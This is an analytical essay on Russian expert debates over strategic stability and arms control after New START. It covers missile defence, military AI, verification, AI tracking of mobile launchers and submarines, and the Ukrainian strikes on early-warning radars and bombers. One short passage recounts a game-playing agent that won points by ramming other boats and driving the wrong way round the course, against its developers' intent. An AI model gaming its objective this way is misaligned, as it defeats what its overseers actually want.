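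Kashin's chapter in the SIPRI volume had already treated military AI more as a set of Russian projects than as a danger. His examples included a combat robot for the Strategic Missile Forces and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia says will strengthen its ability to retaliate. A South Korean chapter in the same book called for a ban on weapons like Poseidon, partly because an explosion would scatter the contents of the drone's reactor as well as fallout from its warhead.

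On general AI, the analyst Andrei Masalovich told *Argumenty i Fakty* in September 2026 that systems built on present algorithms would not threaten humanity's existence for at least ten years. Such forecasts have a poor record, as Scheftelowitsch's sceptical essay inadvertently shows. He recalled that at the start of 2016 people thought the board game Go would require general AI, and that a narrow program beat a champion that March. He also listed proving mathematical statements among the things computers still did badly, but AI now proves difficult theorems.

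The most common Russian reply is that AI is only a tool. Mikhail Oseevsky, head of the telecommunications company Rostelecom, told Vesti in December 2026 that AI is not an independent entity and that people control it. He added that without global rules it could become a weapon of mass destruction like the nuclear bomb. Kozyulin similarly ends his lecture by saying that people who fear AI really fear the person behind it. His example is Urfin Jus, the carpenter in a Soviet children's book who brings an army of wooden soldiers to life.

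This is a good answer to anyone who blames software for a general's decision. But an earlier slide in the same lecture describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to win points by ramming other boats and driving the wrong way round the course, though its developers hadn't told it to and didn't want that result.

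## Should arms control cover all strategic technologies or nuclear weapons first?

New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and put no limits on missile defence, cyber weapons or AI. Russian specialists had argued for years about whether a successor should cover these technologies too. One camp holds that nuclear limits make no sense on their own, because missile defence, precision weapons, satellites, cyber attacks and AI now also affect the strategic balance. The other camp, Alexei Arbatov's, would start with the nuclear weapons that inspectors already know how to count. Its members expect that if governments insist on limiting all these technologies together, they will fail to agree on any limits.

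### The Foreign Ministry's single framework

Since about 2020, Russian diplomats have called for a new "security equation", one framework for all weapons that can do strategic damage, nuclear or non-nuclear, offensive or defensive. The non-nuclear weapons are conventional, cyber and space weapons that can be used for tasks once reserved for nuclear weapons, such as destroying a missile in its silo.

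The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A purely nuclear treaty limits how many missiles a country has, but not how many would survive a first strike or get through missile defences. The United States could comply fully with such a treaty and still weaken Russia's ability to retaliate by building interceptors, or conventional missiles accurate enough to hit silos.

In May 1972 Moscow and Washington limited both offence and defence by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles on the same day. Russia still resents the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The precedent only partly supports the Foreign Ministry's position, because the two governments linked offence and defence but limited them in separate agreements. Those agreements covered large objects that satellites could see, and the governments did not have to work out how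 many interceptors were worth one submarine.

New START also limited one kind of strategic non-nuclear weapon. A conventional warhead on a long-range ballistic missile counted towards the treaty's limit in the same way as a nuclear one, because the treaty covered the launcher.

A single framework for all strategic technologies came closest to being negotiated in autumn 2021, when Russian and American officials agreed to set up two working groups. One was to discuss the principles of future arms control, and the other "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to include non-nuclear weapons. Washington suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is unknown whether the second group could have reached an agreement.

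Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping took the official position further in their May 2025 joint statement on global strategic stability. They accused the United States of denying the link between offensive and defensive arms by planning the Golden Dome missile shield. They also called for a treaty against weapons in space, but proposed no specific limit on military AI.

Sergei Karaganov and Dmitry Suslov, who share the Foreign Ministry's doubts about purely nuclear treaties, had already criticized a similar statement that Putin and Xi signed in 2016. They wrote that it was right in substance but stretched strategic stability to cover international security as a whole, which made the term useless as a tool. The 2025 text has the same problem, because it is hard to see what a negotiator could trade for an alliance's expansion in the way that interceptors can be traded for missiles.

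According to Alexander Nikitin's chapter in Bogdanov and colleagues, China declined to continue informal nuclear talks with the United States. It said that the countries with the largest arsenals, which include Russia, must first make substantial cuts.

### Karaganov and Suslov's case against counting

The fullest Russian argument against new nuclear treaties is still the one Karaganov and Suslov published in 2019, after the expert meeting at the Foreign Ministry. The eleven non-government participants who agreed to be named include both of them, Natalia Romashkina, Dmitry Stefanovich and Alexander Yermakov, but not Arbatov. Romashkina, Stefanovich and Yermakov all later wrote for the annual volume that Arbatov edits, so the camps are less separate than their conclusions suggest.

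The participants could not agree on whether the newest Russian missiles were stabilizing, whether cyber weapons could deter anyone, or whether hackers could cause an unauthorized launch. They also disagreed about AI, since it could improve early warning but also help an attacker find mobile missiles and submarines.

Some Russian experts wanted to let the treaties collapse without replacing them, arguing that new Russian weapons would deter everyone for at least ten years. Karaganov and Suslov disagreed because they thought having no rules at all would make an accidental war more likely. This puts them in the middle of the debate, though still far from Arbatov.

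Karaganov and Suslov base their argument on a broad definition of strategic stability, which covers any armed clash between nuclear powers. They dropped the older wording about incentives for a first strike because they thought no nuclear power was planning a surprise attack. They saw the danger as an unintended clash. The traditionalists at the meeting replied that a conventional war between nuclear powers does not breach strategic stability if it stays conventional. Karaganov and Suslov answered that no mechanism exists to keep such a war conventional.

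They are right about the mechanism, but their definition makes stability depend on things no treaty can measure, including the quality of political elites. They also complain of "strategic parasitism", meaning that people are so used to peace that they no longer fear war. They find it mainly in the West and, to a lesser degree, in Russia.

They give four reasons why numerical limits no longer work:

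- China will not join, and a strict inspection regime between Russia and China would poison a friendly relationship. In their view, such regimes are for adversaries who expect each other to cheat.
- Nuclear and non-nuclear weapons now overlap so much that negotiators cannot say which ones a treaty should cover.
- No formula can say how much a cyber weapon or an underwater nuclear drone "weighs" against an ordinary missile, so nobody can calculate whether two countries are equal.
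- Equality is unnecessary anyway, because a country deters an attack if it can do unacceptable damage in return, however many weapons the attacker has.

They add that failed talks would do harm, by increasing suspicion and giving Washington an excuse to abandon New START.

The fourth reason undermines the third, because a treaty needs a formula for calculating equality only if deterrence requires equality. Otherwise, two governments could agree on a maximum number of missiles as long as each was satisfied that this number was enough.

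Karaganov and Suslov also believe that new Russian weapons guarantee Russia's ability to retaliate for ten to fifteen years, whatever the United States builds. Yet they call further nuclear limits "openly dangerous" because of the growth in American non-nuclear weapons. If they are right about retaliation, a ceiling near the present level would do Russia very little harm.

The new weapons have not proved impossible to count. New START covered the Avangard glider because it flies on an intercontinental missile, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in November 2019. The Poseidon underwater drone and the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile fell outside the treaty, but negotiators could have added them to the list of counted weapons without deciding what each was "worth".

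### What they would do instead

Karaganov and Suslov want nuclear powers to make stronger mutual deterrence their common aim and stop treating deterrence as something to overcome one day. They call the official goal of a world without nuclear weapons largely hypocritical. In their view, Russia should neither cut its arsenal nor join an arms race. It should display its weapons, sometimes by inviting foreigners to see them, and state publicly what it would do if attacked.

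The rest of their programme concerns communication and behaviour:

- **Contacts.** Permanent lines between militaries, for use in a cyber attack, a collision at sea or an exercise that looks like preparation for war, and regular briefings on doctrine and new weapons.
- **Cyber.** No attacks on early-warning satellites, government communications or nuclear forces, an agreed list of forbidden civilian targets, and joint investigations to find out who was behind an attack.
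- **Space.** No attacks on warning satellites, no tests that destroy a satellite and leave debris, and no weapons in orbit for hitting targets on the ground.
- **Missiles near borders.** Agreed distances, and limits on how many precision weapons a country may deploy within them, but no limits on production.
- **AI.** Rules of conduct in the medium term. At a minimum, each government should know how the others approach the subject.

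These are mostly good ideas, and several would help in the accidents that worry them. But the limits on weapons near borders are numerical limits, which they had just described as unworkable. They apparently object less to numerical limits when the weapons are close to Russia.

They supported extending New START until 2026, but only as a stopgap. As a compromise, they suggested that the two countries could drop the treaty's ceilings but keep its inspections and information exchanges. Putin later offered to keep the ceilings without the inspections and exchanges.

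### Arbatov's case for starting with nuclear weapons

Karaganov and Suslov summarise the traditional arms controllers' case fairly, though they do not name Arbatov. The traditionalists want to continue Russian-American limits on strategic nuclear arms and to exclude third countries and non-nuclear weapons. They argue that other countries' arsenals are much smaller and that no conventional or cyber weapon is as destructive as a nuclear one. Karaganov and Suslov dismiss this as a process for its own sake. Even some sceptics at their meeting liked the idea, if only because talks would make relations with Washington look better.

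Arbatov wrote a 2018 study with Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov on the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces, but he argues that arms control should deal with nuclear weapons first. Governments have counted missiles and bombers for half a century and know how to do it. If they delay an agreement on those weapons until they can also agree on satellites, cyber attacks and AI, they will lose a nuclear agreement they could have reached.

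Some of the best evidence for this comes from his opponents, Karaganov and Suslov. They predicted that in new talks the Americans would want to limit Russia's newest strategic weapons and its short-range nuclear weapons, while the Russians would want to limit American missile defence, military space programmes and precision weapons. The two lists hardly overlap, and Karaganov and Suslov concluded that common ground would probably be prohibitively hard to find. This is a good argument against the comprehensive talks that the Foreign Ministry wants, but a much weaker one against renewing limits that both countries had already accepted.

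Arbatov's camp has a weaker case on China. In 2019, some experts at the Foreign Ministry forecast that China could have 500 to 600 warheads on strategic missiles and aircraft within five years, and more than 1,000 by about 2030. Most Russian and American specialists doubted that Beijing would choose to build that many. By mid-2024, according to Nikitin, the Pentagon put China's whole arsenal at more than 600 warheads and expected about 1,000 by 2030.

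Nikitin points out that even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half of what Russia or the United States has today, counting reserves. A treaty between Russia and the United States can therefore still make military sense, but it already faces a political problem. Bogdanov and colleagues report that experts close to the Republicans want larger American forces to face Russia and China at the same time.

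### What the 2026 volume says about new technologies

Arbatov's *Strategic Review 2025* went to press three weeks before New START expired. In the introduction, Bogdanov and colleagues name three pillars of arms control that were in danger: New START, the ban on nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the first two fell, they expected the third to follow fairly soon, and then the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, and possibly even those on chemical and biological weapons. This prediction is too mechanical, because countries have their own reasons for not wanting their neighbours to have nerve gas, and would still have them without a limit on Russian missiles. But it explains the urgency of the conclusion, which calls for "emergency measures" to save the main parts of the system and leaves its further development for later.

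New START allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and by late 2025 there was no time to write a new treaty. The authors therefore hoped for parallel political promises. Putin had offered on 22 September 2025 to observe the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, and Donald Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea.

The offer formally put nuclear weapons first, but it included a condition that reflected the Foreign Ministry's wider concerns. Russia would keep to the limits only if the United States did the same and avoided steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence". Moscow could apply the second part of this condition to almost anything, including Golden Dome.

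#### Golden Dome

Yermakov's chapter on the shield is calmer than the Russian-Chinese statement. He writes that existing American defences could at best stop a few primitive long-range missiles. Trump said the new system would cost $175 billion and promised to have it working by the end of his term, but Yermakov does not expect its most controversial part, interceptors in orbit, to be deployed by then.

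He explains that satellites keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. To stop even several missiles launched together from one area, the United States would need thousands of interceptors in orbit, and it would have to keep replacing those that fell. Russia or China could overload the system by launching many missiles at once.

Yermakov suspects that the American military has the more modest aim of protecting missile silos rather than cities. Defending a city requires stopping nearly every warhead, but an imperfect shield could still save enough silos. On this reading, the Dome would strengthen America's ability to retaliate without the large increase in warheads that would start an arms race. This is more reassuring than the usual Russian account, though a shield that protects silos could also intercept part of a weakened retaliatory strike. Yermakov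 still expects the Dome to shape any future talks on strategic and space weapons, so missile defence still has a place in a volume that puts nuclear weapons first.

#### Artificial intelligence

Much of Romashkina and Stefanovich's chapter on AI is about battlefield systems, including drone swarms, Russian and American robots, and an Israeli targeting system called the Gospel. By various accounts, the Gospel identifies between 3,000 and 15,000 targets a month. Romashkina and Stefanovich doubt that the officers who approve these targets can examine so many properly.

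Romashkina and Stefanovich list mostly familiar uses of AI in nuclear forces, such as early warning, strike planning and supply. They add that AI could help choose safer patrol routes for aircraft, mobile missiles and submarines.

At the strategic level, they see the greatest danger in AI that uses very large satellite constellations to locate nuclear forces in real time. They add that it would be truly destabilizing only in combination with weapons that can reach those forces quickly.

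Bogdanov and colleagues decline to give an overall verdict. They write that AI might increase strategic stability if governments oversee it internationally, or at least cooperate, and that the most urgent task is to stop armed forces from introducing it piecemeal without thinking through the consequences. They recommend talks between several countries on good practice, on how each expects its adversaries to react, and on shared terms. In the introduction, they say more bluntly that AI technologies "cannot be controlled using traditional arms control methods".

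The two camps largely agree about AI. Both want governments to discuss it, and neither proposes a treaty with numerical limits. They disagree about whether nuclear limits should wait until those talks produce results.

### How much the other weapons change the sum

Karaganov and Suslov cite an alarming figure from Dmitry Rogozin, who as deputy prime minister in 2013 said that American precision weapons could knock out 90 percent of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. They note that experts' estimates are somewhat lower, and the weapons needed for such a strike did not fully exist in 2019. But the figure is useful as a worst case. Suppose a conventional strike really destroyed nine warheads in ten, and a future shield then stopped half of the rest:

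| Russian warheads deployed | Survive the strike | Arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 (the New START limit) | 155 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 500 | 50 | 25 |

Seventy-eight warheads is close to the number of American targets, 80, that the Soviets once estimated they could destroy in retaliation. No American president would accept that damage to disarm Russia. At 500 warheads, the damage would still be terrible, but Russian generals could begin to worry that better sensors or a few more interceptors might reduce it to almost nothing.

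The calculation is crude because it treats all warheads as equally easy to destroy and leaves out an attack on the command system that would order their launch. Even so, it suggests that both camps are right, but about different treaties. Russia could safely renew limits near the old level without any agreement on missile defence or AI. If a treaty required deep cuts, the Foreign Ministry would have good reason to raise the other strategic technologies as well.

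### What inspectors could check

New START relied on a fairly simple routine for checking nuclear weapons:

1. Every six months, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and where they were. Each missile had its own identifying number.
2. Between lists, they notified each other when weapons moved, entered service or left it.
3. Satellites watched the bases. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.
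4. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. On ten of these they went to bases with deployed weapons, where they could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, under covers that hid the design.

Ten visits sound too few for hundreds of missiles, but cheating on a useful scale is hard to hide from random checks. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, the chance that ten random inspections would catch at least one is

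1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

and over two years it rises to 88 percent. A government planning to cheat would have to accept those odds every year. This works because a crew cannot secretly remove a warhead from a missile in the hours between the inspectors' choice and their arrival at the silo.

Software violations could be hidden from inspectors, because an operator can replace a forbidden program with a permitted one in minutes and restore it after they leave. In the formula, the chance of detecting cheating on any one visit falls from one in ten to almost nothing, and even a hundred visits would help very little. Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint to prove that a program was identical to an approved version, but not that it would still be running the next week or that there was no second computer in another building.

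A neural network is even harder to inspect, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the network will do in a crisis. Generals would also refuse to let foreigners examine the software of a nuclear command system, since they might find a way to break into it.

Neither camp names a limit on AI that it considers checkable. Karaganov and Suslov want rules of conduct and give no method of verification for AI. Romashkina and Stefanovich mention other experts' proposals for a formal promise to keep AI out of certain weapons, but do not explain how anyone would confirm it. The difference is clearest next to the other limits that the two camps discuss:

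| Limit | Who discusses it | What others could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic missiles, bombers and warheads | Bogdanov and colleagues | Launchers from space, warheads by inspection | Warheads in storage |
| Precision weapons near borders | Karaganov and Suslov | Bases and large launchers | Missiles on ships, or inside ordinary-looking containers |
| Tests that destroy satellites | Karaganov and Suslov | Debris, which radars can track | Jamming, lasers and hacking |
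| Cyber attacks on warning satellites | Karaganov and Suslov | Some of the damage, afterwards | Who did it, and malicious code that is still dormant |
| AI in particular weapons | Romashkina and Stefanovich | The weapon itself | The program inside it |

The table supports Arbatov's order of work, although some items after the first are also feasible. A ban on destructive anti-satellite tests would be easy to monitor, and the two countries could agree to it before finishing a nuclear treaty. The Russian-Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space is a worse candidate because it leaves verification to a possible later protocol.

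Governments could also limit some of AI's effects indirectly, by restricting the weapons and satellites it is used with. The American military wants AI to coordinate the sensors, launchers and interceptors in Golden Dome. Nobody can inspect the coordinating software, but other countries can see rocket launches and track satellites. They could therefore check a limit on the number of satellites in an interceptor system, as long as the Pentagon declared which satellites belonged to it. If AI that finds mobile missiles is dangerous mainly alongside weapons that can reach them quickly, governments could limit where those weapons are based.

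This would not deal with small drones. Romashkina and Stefanovich cite Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, in which the attackers activated remotely controlled weapons close to the airfields. No satellite would have counted those weapons in advance. Limits on hardware work best for expensive weapons, and AI is making some cheap ones more capable.

### After New START

The treaty's verification had been failing for years before it expired. The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the numerical limits. Putin's offer in September 2025 would have extended the limits without restoring inspections. Satellites could still have counted silos and submarines, but inspectors could not have checked how many warheads each missile carried.

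In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said that Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability. He added that there was no dialogue yet, and that a productive one would first require noticeable changes in American policy towards Russia. He also wanted Britain and France to take part in any talks, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. That is defensible, because both have nuclear weapons and belong to NATO. But each new participant brings new demands, which is what Arbatov's camp complains about.

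On 20 November, just after Putin, Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, Ryabkov told reporters that the meeting could become "a certain starting point". However, he saw no grounds to say that Russia would begin a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, RIA Novosti reported. According to *Kommersant*, he favoured looking beyond nuclear weapons because new kinds of arms were appearing and it would be "rash" to reduce stability to nuclear ones.

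The second remark restates the demand for a single framework, and the first shows its result so far. Ryabkov did not claim that the framework was the only obstacle. The war in Ukraine, American policy and China's refusal to accept limits would have made any treaty difficult in 2026. It is therefore unfair to blame the whole failure on the demand for a comprehensive deal, but it is hard to find anything that demand has achieved.

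The situation has moved closer to Karaganov and Suslov's programme than to Arbatov's, because nuclear powers are promising to talk and no treaty limits their strategic arsenals. The match is imperfect, since Karaganov and Suslov advised against starting with three-way talks, arguing that Russian, American and Chinese ideas were too far apart and nobody would speak frankly. They also thought inspections and data exchanges were worth keeping after the numerical limits had gone, but Russia and the United States no longer have either.

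## Can AI make Russia's retaliatory forces vulnerable?

Russia deters a nuclear attack because no attacker could expect to destroy all its missiles before Russia launched some of them. Concrete and steel protect the missiles in silos. Mobile launchers and submarines rely on concealment, which AI might take away. If software could track most of these launchers and submarines, the Foreign Ministry's demand to negotiate about all strategic technologies together would look much stronger, and Arbatov's plan to start with nuclear weapons would look riskier. So far there is little sign that AI can do this, though bombers and radars, which Russia cannot hide, have turned out to be easy targets.

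### Finding launchers and submarines

A mobile launcher is a very large truck that carries one missile. Ordinary satellite cameras cannot see it at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but their images are hard to interpret, and a satellite in low orbit can observe any one road for only a few minutes at a time. Drones can watch for longer if they survive air defences.

Software could combine these sources faster than people can. It could compare each radar image with the previous one, detect an empty garage or fresh tracks, calculate which roads the truck could have reached, and send the next drone there. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes algorithms that merge such data quickly enough to track launchers almost in real time. Michael Horowitz is an American political scientist who worked on new military capabilities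 at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024.

Combining sources helps because each misses different things. If three sources each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a given launcher, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent. But a launcher in a tunnel is hidden from all three, and every extra source adds false detections.

Submarine hunters rely mostly on sound. Underwater microphones record engines and propellers, along with whales, waves and merchant ships, and trained software can pick out faint patterns in the noise. It can also predict how sound will travel through water of a given temperature, which helps determine where to search. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people do. A navy could also place sensors in narrow passages,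 such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

The attacker must then hit what it has found. In a 2017 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov give flight times of two to two and a half hours for subsonic cruise missiles from forward positions, and 40 to 60 minutes for a hypersonic glider from the United States. A truck driving at 40 km/h could be 80 to 100 km away when the cruise missile arrived, and 27 to 40 km away when the glider did.

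The attacker could correct the weapon's course by radio, but Russia could jam the link. The attacker could instead enable the weapon to recognise a launcher by itself, which is where AI would help most. But a glider would probably have to slow down sharply to search by itself, giving air defences a chance to shoot it down.

Silos pose a different problem for an attacker, who knows where they are but needs accuracy to destroy them. Arbatov and his co-authors cite Russian military analysts who calculated how many conventional cruise missiles it would take to be 95 percent sure of destroying one silo. It would take 14 missiles if half of them landed within 5 metres of the target, and 35 if half landed within 8 metres. The Tatishchevo missile base has about 90 silos, so targeting all of them would take about 3,150 of the less accurate missiles. By one unconfirmed estimate, the United States could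 have had about 6,300 Tomahawks by 2020. Better guidance, perhaps with AI, could reduce the number needed for Tatishchevo to about 1,260, but many other bases are out of range of missiles launched from the sea.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Russia has 100 mobile launchers with four warheads each, and an attacker destroys 90 percent of the launchers it finds. The number of surviving warheads is

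400 × (1 − 0.9 × share of launchers found).

American defences then stop 50 of the warheads that Russia fires back.

| Launchers found | Warheads that survive | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 364 | 314 |
| 50% | 220 | 170 |
| 90% | 76 | 26 |

The same 50 interceptions stop 14 percent of the retaliation in the first row and 66 percent in the last. This is why Russian authors analyse sensors and missile defence together.

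In the crudest version of this fear, as Arbatov and his co-authors describe it, an attack achieves Rogozin's figure of 90 percent and leaves Russia 50 to 60 missiles. The United States had more than 300 interceptors by Russian estimates in 2017, but the comparison is misleading because many of them are built for shorter-range missiles. The three authors are more concerned that a defence too weak to stop a massive strike might still stop a limited one, since Russian strategists were counting on limited nuclear strikes to halt a conventional air campaign.

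Even the outcome in the last row would be a catastrophe for the attacker, since 26 warheads could destroy 26 cities. Reducing that number to zero is extremely hard. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Russia can also increase the number of launchers that survive. The next table starts from the worst case, in which the attacker finds 90 percent of the launchers, and assumes that the attacker has enough weapons for 90 targets.

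| What Russia does | Warheads that survive | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 26 |
| Chooses safer routes, so the attacker finds only 70% | 148 | 98 |
| Adds 100 convincing decoys, which draw half the attacker's weapons | 238 | 188 |
| Keeps moving, so half the weapons aimed at launchers arrive too late | 238 | 188 |
| Uses decoys and keeps moving | 319 | 269 |

The 2017 chapter lists decoys and movement among its countermeasures. Both are old methods that AI could improve. Romashkina and Stefanovich suggest using AI to choose patrol routes. Software could also learn which camouflage fools image recognition by testing it on commercial satellite pictures. Crude camouflage against AI is already in use in the war in Ukraine. A photograph in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) shows a Russian military vehicle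 with zebra-like stripes, which its crew hoped would confuse AI-assisted drones.

The attacker's software will also get better at recognising decoys, so none of these gains is permanent. But Russia controls the roads and the airspace and can rehearse on its own territory, while an attacker would have to get nearly everything right on the first attempt.

However, most of these measures depend on warning. Launchers in light shelters, submarines in port and bombers on airfields are fairly easy to destroy, and a government that waits too long to disperse them loses much of the benefit of dispersal. Dispersing them during a crisis can also look like preparation for an attack.

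### From a conventional strike to a nuclear one

Nobody has to plan a disarming strike for Russia's retaliatory forces to come under attack. Nuclear and conventional forces share bases, satellites and sometimes missiles, so a conventional war can damage nuclear forces by accident. This is entanglement, and the 2017 chapter remains the fullest Russian account of it. Put in order, its main sequence runs as follows:

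1. Russia and NATO begin a local conventional war, for instance in Eastern Europe or the Arctic. Each side believes that it is defending itself.
2. NATO attacks airfields and naval bases to stop Russian conventional operations. Strategic bombers and missile submarines use the same bases as ordinary aircraft and ships, for economic and administrative reasons, so NATO may destroy some of them without meaning to.
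3. Each side attacks the other's communications satellites. Some of these also serve nuclear forces, and they share high orbits with early-warning satellites, which the attacks may hit by mistake.
4. Russian leaders see their nuclear forces and warning system shrinking. They cannot tell whether this is a side effect of the fighting or the start of a disarming strike.
5. They order a limited nuclear strike, perhaps against the airfields and naval bases that the attacks are coming from. They expect the United States to stop, or to reply on the same scale.
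6. The United States replies with a large-scale nuclear attack.

Step 5 is the most speculative because no government has been in that position. The chapter's evidence for it comes mostly from the writings of Russian military and industrial specialists. Sergei Sukhanov, a senior designer of strategic defence systems, argued in 2010 that Russia could not defend the whole country against a large air campaign and should therefore deter one with nuclear use limited enough to avoid escalation. The three authors consider such ideas "as artificial as they are dangerous".

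The chapter barely mentions AI, but AI could make two of the steps more likely. At step 2, it would help conventional weapons reach more targets. At step 4, a Russian general who believed that the Americans had software for tracking launchers would have more reason to think an accidental hit was deliberate. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer expect AI to worsen entanglement especially if both the attacker and the victim believe it has made conventional attacks more effective.

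### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

Ukraine has since attacked two of the things on the chapter's list of sensitive targets, early-warning radars and strategic bombers. The radars came first.

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the early-warning station at Armavir in southern Russia. Satellite images later confirmed damage to at least one of its two Voronezh-DM radars, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). A few days later, Ukraine attacked a similar radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

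Ukrainian officials said that Russia used the radars to monitor Ukrainian forces and weapons in the south, but independent analysts doubted it. The nuclear policy expert James Acton calculated that the Armavir radar could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and that the Orsk radar, which faces Kazakhstan, was even less likely to be useful in the war. Podvig pointed out that the Armavir radar is about 500 km from Crimea and cannot detect anything there below an altitude of roughly 20 km. In a post that Charter97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’* reproduces, he added that the radar might not be connected to air defences there.

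If they are right, Ukraine damaged part of Russia's nuclear warning system for little military gain. The attack also mattered because, the 2017 chapter suggests, Russian commanders without warning satellites would probably wait to launch until ground radars confirmed an attack or an enemy destroyed those radars. Washington told Kyiv it was concerned. In Moscow, Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response", and Dmitry Rogozin, by then a senator, speculated that the United States might have directed the attacks.

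Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine arguably allowed it to, because the doctrine covered attacks on facilities needed for nuclear retaliation, a point raised in The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal*. But Russia still had its other radars and its satellites. The radars at Armavir and Orsk face south, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic. No American attack was under way, so the damage at Armavir did not cause Russia to miss one.

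AI's role in the attacks on the radars is unclear. Chernavskikh and Palayer list them among Ukraine's uses of AI-enabled drones, but Liang's detailed account does not mention AI. Ukraine did not need AI to find the targets, since an early-warning radar is the size of a large building and does not move. At most, software could have helped the drones navigate.

### The doctrine of November 2024

Six months after the radar attacks, Vladimir Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists the dangers that Russia wants to deter separately from the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

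Of the ten dangers, those involving technology are an adversary's nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, missile defences, medium-range missiles, precision and hypersonic weapons, combat drones, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, anti-satellite weapons and strike weapons in space. The rest include the expansion of alliances, large exercises near Russia's borders, nuclear weapons on the territory of non-nuclear countries, and attempts to cut off part of Russia.

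Neither AI nor reconnaissance satellites appear in the doctrine, although the calculation above depends on satellites as much as on interceptors. Officials evidently still define threats by the weapons an adversary owns rather than by how well it can find targets.

The grounds for possible nuclear use are:

- reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies
- the use of weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad
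- actions against important state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response
- conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity
- reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border

The fourth ground is looser than before. In 2020 it required a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* points out. Russia also now regards aggression by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. According to the Belfer Center, Putin proposed that clause to discourage Western military help for Ukraine.

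All five grounds permit nuclear use without requiring it. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and one of the doctrine's stated principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about when, where and on what scale Russia might do so. Readers therefore cannot predict a launch from these conditions alone, as became obvious the following summer.

### The bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields with drones it had brought close by truck. Two of the bases, Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the Arctic, housed strategic bombers. Ukraine had spent 18 months preparing the operation, called Spiderweb.

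Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukraine's security service claimed 41 aircraft. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). In *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (2025), Maxim Starchak, a specialist on Russian nuclear policy, counts at least seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, several medium-range Tu-22M3s and at least one A-50 radar aircraft. He writes that Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing the seven would take at least seven years.

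The loss of seven bombers was serious for the air force but only slightly reduced Russia's ability to retaliate. By Starchak's figures, Russia had 60 to 73 strategic bombers at the start of 2025, or 12 to 13 percent of its missiles, bombers and other nuclear carriers. The seven bombers were therefore a little over 1 percent of the carriers.

The drones' operators reportedly picked out the targets themselves. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), Podvig says that "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the bombers were there. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, machine learning at the time could help a drone navigate without satellite signals or stay locked on a target, but an operator generally still had to identify the target. AI may have helped some drones in the last part of their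 flight, but it was not what made the bombers vulnerable.

The bombers were exposed for much more ordinary reasons. Only four Russian airfields were suitable as permanent bases for them, and after earlier attacks on the Engels base, commanders had moved some to Belaya and Olenya, where they stood in the open. New START allowed hangars, but officials had built none, partly because they assumed that nobody would dare to attack nuclear forces. Shortly before the raid on the airfields, the defence minister had inspected a model of a half-open fabric shelter that would not have stopped a drone.

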